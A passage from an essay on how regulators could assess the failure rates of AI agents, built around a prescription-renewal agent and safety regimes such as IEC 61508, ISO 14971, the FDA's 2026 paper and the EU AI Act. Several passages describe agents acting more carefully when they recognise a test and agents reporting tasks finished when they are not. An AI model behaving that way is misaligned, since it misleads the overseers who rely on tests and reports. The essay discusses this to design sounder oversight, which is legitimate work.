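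A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten would be unacceptable for a valve, but it can still be useful here. If the forecast is one failure in 10 million requests, the steroid-cream agent is acceptable even if the true rate is ten times higher. If the forecast is one in 5,000, the maker has a problem even if the true rate is ten times lower. The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered only about 1,000 times as many messages as their tests, and the messages always came from the same source. The researchers didn't test what happens when users change how they write.

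In 2026, Pitre and colleagues built a program that monitors a debate between agents and predicts whether a failure, such as agreeing too early, will happen in the next round. It uses only patterns such as disagreement and changed answers, not the text of the debate. It predicts nearly all the failures, but a regulator would also need to know how many false alarms it raises, because a program that predicted failure in every round would also catch every failure.

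### When the formulas don't hold

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent runs. Suppose the maker's 3,000 tests consist of 300 different messages, each run ten times. If the outcome depends entirely on the message, the maker has effectively done 300 tests, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Usually the correct bound is between these two, because chance also affects the outcome. Ma and colleagues list several sources of random variation besides the model, including tools that return different results and automatic retries that change the course of a run. The maker should report the number of different messages as well as the number of runs.

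The test cases must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one to the other. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 test patients take ibuprofen with apixaban. The bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for the whole group but about 1 in 10 for those 30. A clinic with many arthritis patients should care about the second number. A maker can fix this by testing 3,000 patients who take both drugs, then weighting the results by how common such patients are in each clinic.

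Updates also limit how much evidence real use can provide. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini notes that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If the clinic's agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and the supplier replaces the model every two months, each version handles at most 2,000 renewals. Even if none of them fail, real use can't support a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 670 unless the maker can justify counting evidence from earlier versions.

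More testing does not solve this if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the tests and is more careful in those. Only the other 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence about how it treats real patients, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, there is no bound, however many runs the maker adds. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, as they may have done with the Anthropic models that took harmful actions only after correctly recognising a simulation.

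The maker can look for this by comparing tests with real use. If the order system logs 2 attempts to renew a stopped drug per 10,000 renewals in tests but 20 per 10,000 in the clinic, the test result doesn't apply to the clinic. The AI may have detected that it was being tested, or the test patients may have been unrealistic, and the maker would have to find out which before claiming any failure rate.

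### Correcting for a faulty judge

When a language model judges the results, the maker can correct for its mistakes if people check a sample of its verdicts. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the judge catches and *e* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. If the judge flags a share *r* of all runs, the true failure rate is

(*r* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 renewals, or 3%. Human reviewers find that it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good renewals. The corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.53%, which means about 253 failures. The judge caught about 202 of them and missed about 51, and the other 98 renewals it flagged were fine.

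The corrected total is close to 300 partly by luck, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of good renewals instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would fall by about half, to 1.3%. To tell 1% from 2%, people have to check many hundreds of good renewals, since a sample of 100 would contain only one or two false alarms.

To make this correction, a maker needs separate figures for missed labels and wrong labels, not a single accuracy score. For example, the automatic labels of Pitre and colleagues scored 0.91 against people's labels for broad categories, but that score combines both kinds of error.

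When a test finds no failures, the ones the judge missed matter most. If the judge catches 80% of failures and flags nothing in 3,000 runs, the bound rises from 3/3,000 to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 1 in 800. That is a small change, but 80% is an average over all kinds of failure. If the judge overlooks a passing mention of ibuprofen just as the agent does, it may catch hardly any failures of that kind, and a clean result gives almost no information about them. The maker can measure the judge's catch rate for each kind of failure by planting known mistakes among the runs and counting how many it flags.

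## What the regimes share, where they differ and what could be required of agents

The five regimes ask makers for different kinds of evidence:

| Regime | What it assesses | Failures missing from the list | Does it require a number? | What forces a new assessment | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A safety function, such as closing a valve | Stricter hardware rules for parts that engineers don't fully understand; disciplined development for software | Yes for hardware, no for software | Changes to the system | Regular tests for hidden faults |
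| ISO 21448 | A vehicle function that works as designed | A search for new hazards, plus long test runs | Yes, but the maker sets it | Software changes, and hazards found on the road | The maker monitors incidents and fixes problems |
| ISO 14971 | A medical device in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | Safer design, plus expert judgement of the overall risk | The maker sets criteria and may judge by severity alone | New information about risks | The maker collects feedback and looks for trends |
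| FDA's 2026 paper | The finished device, not the language model alone | A broad examination, trials in clinics and possibly more monitoring | Pass marks, which the maker sets | Changes to the device or its model; the procedure is still open | Repeated tests and reviews of sample cases |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, judged by its stated purpose | Resilience, and monitoring that adds new risks to the list | Thresholds, which the maker sets | A substantial modification | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |

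None of the regimes requires a complete list of failure modes, but they differ in what a maker may offer instead. Under IEC 61508, a designer who can't list every way a sensor fails can add a second sensor. A car maker can run its cars for a long time and count hazardous behaviour, whatever the cause. A medical device maker can choose a design that protects patients even from faults nobody has found. The FDA might accept a broad examination, and under the EU AI Act, a maker can offer a diligent search that continues after the sale.

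Only IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on failure rates, and only for hardware. Under the other four regimes, two companies' prescription agents could both pass even if one failed ten times as often as the other.

Some agents face no such demand. Nannini and colleagues think the EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover software sold without a physical product, and the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with security. If an office assistant isn't high-risk under the AI Act, no EU law requires anyone to check before release that its normal operation won't hurt people.

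### Listing actions and hazards

Nannini and colleagues see the agent maker's basic task as writing a complete inventory, which covers everything the agent can do to the outside world, which data and connected systems it uses, and whom its actions affect. They use the inventory to work out which laws apply, for example by asking whether a tool processes personal data. A safety regulator could also ask what harm each action can do and whether anyone can undo it.

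An inspector can check the inventory against the permissions the agent's accounts have. This is easy for the prescription agent, which can do about eight things. It is much harder for a platform whose customers connect their own tools, because no ready-made software controls permissions action by action across hundreds of tools. A maker could also game the inventory with an entry such as "uses a web browser", which covers almost anything, so the regulator should reject entries too vague to analyse for harm. The record of what the agent did should come from the connected systems, such as the pharmacy's log, because agents sometimes report tasks as finished when they aren't.

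The maker would then analyse the hazards of each action, as Doshi and colleagues did for a calendar agent. The evidence would be a table of unsafe actions, with a rule and a test for each. For the prescription agent, this takes a small team a few days, and they have to repeat part of it whenever the agent gets a new tool. A maker could pad the table with trivial entries or mark awkward entries "not applicable", so a reviewer should check a sample of both.

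Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, go further and ask for a separate argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is good enough. Having two teams list hazards separately could provide some evidence for that argument. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the teams listed 46, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards. Using two teams roughly doubles the cost of the analysis, which seems worthwhile for an agent that acts alone.

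### Counting failures

No regime yet requires a catalogue of observed failures with a stated rule for when to stop collecting, but the work of Pitre and colleagues shows how a maker could produce such a catalogue. The rule might be to stop when the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind falls below 2% and stays there after the maker adds 300 traces from a different clinic. The maker would submit the labelled traces as evidence.

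Most of the work is reading the failures. At ten minutes each, 500 failures take about 83 hours, and if the agent fails once in 200 requests, the maker has to run 100,000 requests to find them. The maker should set the rule before it starts. Otherwise it could stop on the first day the estimate happens to fall below 2%, or merge rare labels to bring the estimate down.

A regulator could also set a maximum failure rate that depends on how bad the result would be. IEC 61508 has such limits for hardware, and the FDA would ask for more evidence when an error could do more harm. ISO 14971's split of probability suggests a way to derive a limit for an agent. Let *h* be the rate of serious harm that the regulator accepts per renewal, and P2 the chance that a wrong order leads to such harm. The highest acceptable error rate is then

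*h* / P2

Suppose the regulator accepts one serious harm per million renewals. If one wrong apixaban order in 10 causes a serious bleed, the agent may get only 1 in 100,000 apixaban renewals wrong. If one wrong order for steroid cream in 1,000 causes serious harm, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough. A maker could support the steroid cream rate with 3,000 error-free test runs, but the apixaban rate would take 300,000.

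Makers can improve such figures by choosing what to count. Before the Utah trial, Doctronic said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. The two figures may measure different things, and the second leaves out the 28% of cases that the system passed to a physician, according to TechTarget. The system recommended renewal in the other 72%, as Fierce Healthcare reports, so it and the physician agreed on a renewal in about 66% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91). An agent can raise its agreement rate just by passing on more of the difficult cases, so the regulator needs to know what share it passes on.

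### Limiting failures nobody has listed

ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends simple limits around an AI, and Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act requires makers to restrict an agent's permissions outside the language model. Hawkins and colleagues add that a system must stay safe even outside the conditions it was designed for, and they call the plan for this a minimum risk strategy. For example, if a patient writes to the prescription agent in a language the maker hasn't tested, the software could send her message to a clinician the same day.

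A cap on orders also limits harm when no one knows what will go wrong. If the order system stops after 50 orders until a clinician has checked a sample, an update that made every order wrong would affect at most 50 patients before the clinician had a chance to notice.

An inspector can test such limits by sending forbidden orders to the order system without using the agent. The limits make the agent less useful and give clinicians more work. They may also be looser than they sound. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the Utah trial excludes higher-risk medications and drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, yet the list of 192 drugs includes apixaban and levothyroxine. The state may define those categories narrowly, but a regulator should inspect the list that the software enforces instead of relying on a description.

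### Outside tests, and tests after a change

The FDA asks whether the outside organisations that might keep hidden test cases could also run parts of the assessment or judge the answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The maker would then submit its product's score as evidence. Innolitics points out that a common test would also let reviewers compare products. But someone has to keep paying clinicians to write new cases, because each use can expose the old ones. If the agent runs on the model supplier's servers, the supplier also receives the test cases.

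A maker could also submit many versions and report only the best score. Suppose the test has 1,000 cases and the maker submits 20 versions, each with a true pass rate of 97%. The best will score about 98% by luck, so the agent will seem to fail a third less often than it does. The test organisation should limit the number of attempts and publish every result.

Several sources, including the FDA's paper and the guide by Reid and colleagues, support repeat testing after a change. For an agent, retesting should follow changes to its model, tools or permissions. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA approval before release. Automated tests after every change cost little, and the evidence is a dated record of each version and its results. Clinician review costs more, but is needed to judge answers of a kind the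 old tests didn't produce.

A maker could evade this requirement by spreading a decline over several updates. If the rule allows a decline of 0.2 percentage points per update, ten updates that each lose 0.15 points take an agent from 99% to 97.5% without breaking it. The maker should therefore compare each version with the last one the regulator assessed. An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any update, so the maker should also repeat the tests at fixed intervals.

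### Incident reports

The AI Act requires reports of serious harm. According to Healthesystems, Doctronic has to send Utah a monthly report on requests, decisions and physicians' reviews. Reporting requirements for agents should also cover near misses, such as a wrong order that a pharmacist caught.

The report should be prompt, even if the maker doesn't yet know the cause. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best AI systems identified the agent responsible for a team's failure in only 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. A first report could simply describe what happened and include the trace.

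A maker can keep its incident count low by not looking for incidents. The regulator should therefore ask how many traces people have read, and accept incident reports from others. Nugteren wants users, researchers and civil society groups to be able to report failures that involve several agents. Pharmacists would be a good source of reports on the prescription agent, since they see the orders and often know what else the patient takes.

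### A file for the prescription agent at two levels

The clinic could have its agent draft renewals for a clinician to approve, or let it send them alone. The maker's file would look different in each case:

| Demand | Drafting for approval | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of actions | Met: the agent can read, draft and reply, but not send orders | Met: about eight actions |
| Hazard analysis | Met if it includes a clinician who approves without reading | Met for orders, but not for free-text replies |
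| Failure catalogue | Met: clinicians' corrections supply the failures | Partly met: staff have to find failures by reading traces |
| Maximum failure rate | Partly met: the maker has to test agent and clinician together | Within reach for steroid cream, much harder for apixaban |
| Limits on unlisted failures | Met for orders, if clinicians have time to check | Met for doses, stopped drugs and number of orders, but not for replies |
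| Outside test | Not yet: no organisation keeps a suitable one | Not yet |
| Tests after changes | Met if the supplier announces new models | Met on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Met for mistakes that clinicians catch | Partly met: harm may appear weeks later, in another hospital |

The drafting file depends heavily on how well clinicians check. The maker could measure this by planting 200 wrong drafts in a test copy of the system. Suppose clinicians catch 180 of them, or 90%. If the agent gets 1 draft in 200 wrong, and clinicians catch its real mistakes at the same rate, 1 wrong order in 2,000 gets through. An agent working alone would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to do as well, and the maker would need 6,000 error-free runs to show it.

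An error rate of 1 in 2,000 is far above the limit of 1 in 100,000 for apixaban. But clinicians without an agent make mistakes too, and a regulator should find out how many before it sets the limit. If they get 1 apixaban renewal in 1,000 wrong, an agent would have to be a hundred times better than present care to meet the strict limit. A limit of 1 in 5,000 would be more reasonable. The agent would still have to be five times better than clinicians, a margin justified because the same fault can recur in every clinic that uses it. The maker would then need 15,000 runs without an error instead of 300,000. At two minutes per run, clinicians could check them in 500 hours instead of 10,000.

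The agent could then renew steroid cream on its own, provided it sends only approved replies. It should only draft apixaban renewals until the maker has completed those runs and set up a way to learn about bleeds, such as calling patients a month later. The regulator would approve each drug and action separately instead of the whole product.

A rule that blocks stopped drugs needs a record of what a doctor has stopped, so Doctronic has a further problem if its system can't see the patient's health record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the trial should require access to health records. It compared the advantages of access with the information American doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair way to decide whether the system is worse than a doctor, but a doctor who lacks the record is a poor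 standard for a drug like apixaban.

The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board in a June letter to ensure strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to the Associated Press. The figures released by then came from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state had begun an independent review. A regulator should wait for such a review to finish before it lets an agent act alone.

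### Other ways to regulate agents

Regulators could instead allow agents only in narrow uses. Faroldi supports this for settings where someone can measure how often an agent breaks set rules, and the two-level file is a version of this approach. A maker might try to avoid the restriction by splitting one risky agent into several harmless-looking parts. Nugteren reports that draft guidelines published by the European Commission in May 2026 would prevent this by treating linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. The guidelines wouldn't cover agents under separate control, such as the clinic's agent and a patient's own assistant.

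Limits on use are also hard to enforce when general-purpose assistants are widely available. A clinic can tell nurses not to renew prescriptions with an office AI assistant, but denying the assistant access to the order system is safer.

Faroldi proposes governing general agents more like the law governs people. The law sets duties and prohibitions and expects people to understand them, rather than listing every foreseeable misuse of a human being. He argues that general agents resemble people in three ways: they can respond to reasons if their developers design them well, their behaviour is too varied to control with physical restraints alone, and nobody can reliably tell from outside whether they accept a rule or merely comply with it. Developers would therefore build agents that treat legal rules as reasons for action.

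An agent's acceptance of its rules would be useful in situations the rule-writers didn't foresee. But if nobody can tell acceptance from compliance, a regulator still has to rely on tests, monitoring and limits. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 intrusion, even plain instructions soon lost much of their effect. People also have licences, money and freedom to lose, while penalties for an agent's mistakes have to fall on a company.

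Eric Bressman, who has proposed licensing medical AI, told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and expect confusion among regulators. Until it is clear which regulator has authority, treating agents like licensed professionals could leave patients with less protection than ordinary device law gives them.

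Regulators could also rely on liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, covers software and makes producers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent. Nannini and colleagues note that failure to meet the AI Act's requirements is strong evidence of a defect. Faroldi suggests studying mandatory insurance, along with backstop liability for developers.

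Insurance could reward makers for measuring failures. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 renewals a year, each serious bleed costs €200,000, and the evidence is consistent with one to ten such bleeds a year. The expected annual cost is then between €200,000 and €2 million. A cautious insurer would charge close to the higher figure, so a maker that could prove the lower one would save well over €1 million a year.

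Insurance can't replace characterisation, because an insurer needs a failure rate to set a price. According to an analysis cited by Nannini and colleagues, many traditional insurers are excluding AI, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks they can estimate. That leaves new and catastrophic risks uninsured. Liability also works only if someone connects the harm to the agent.

The last alternative is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that paying for evidence before sale can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring spreads the cost over time. That is a good reason to start small, where harm is limited or reversible, with a permission that expires unless the company supplies the evidence. Utah's agreement has some of these features. It runs for 12 months, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical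 Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes each such agreement as a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules.

The bargain also requires companies to accept the monitoring. The device industry group AdvaMed told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" new monitoring requirements could undermine both safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive. The group prefers to build on existing quality rules. If a regulator asked for less evidence before sale and then relied on the existing rules afterwards, it would learn less at both stages.

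### Too strict or too loose

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools for patients and discourage investment. Strict demands also favour large firms, because much of the cost doesn't depend on sales. If a file costs €500,000, a company with a million renewals a year pays 50 cents for each, while one with 10,000 pays €50. Shared test cases would help small companies. Granting permission drug by drug would also help, because a company could start with steroid creams and submit a much smaller file.

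Delay can also harm people. A comment in Medical Economics points out that a patient whose blood pressure tablets run out weeks before the next available appointment may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. The regulator should therefore consider the harm from waiting when it decides how much evidence to demand.

Loose rules, by contrast, could let a maker complete every document described here and still know little about its agent, because a long hazard table can be wrong and a risk rating can rest on a guess. The regulator could check by asking the maker to predict its agent's failures. Before each quarter, the maker would state how many orders for stopped drugs the order system will block, how many cases the agent will pass on and how many mistakes reviewers will find. If it predicts 20 blocked orders and the system blocks 18, the maker probably understands that failure mode.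 If the system blocks 200, the maker should have to find out why before the agent gets permission to do anything more.
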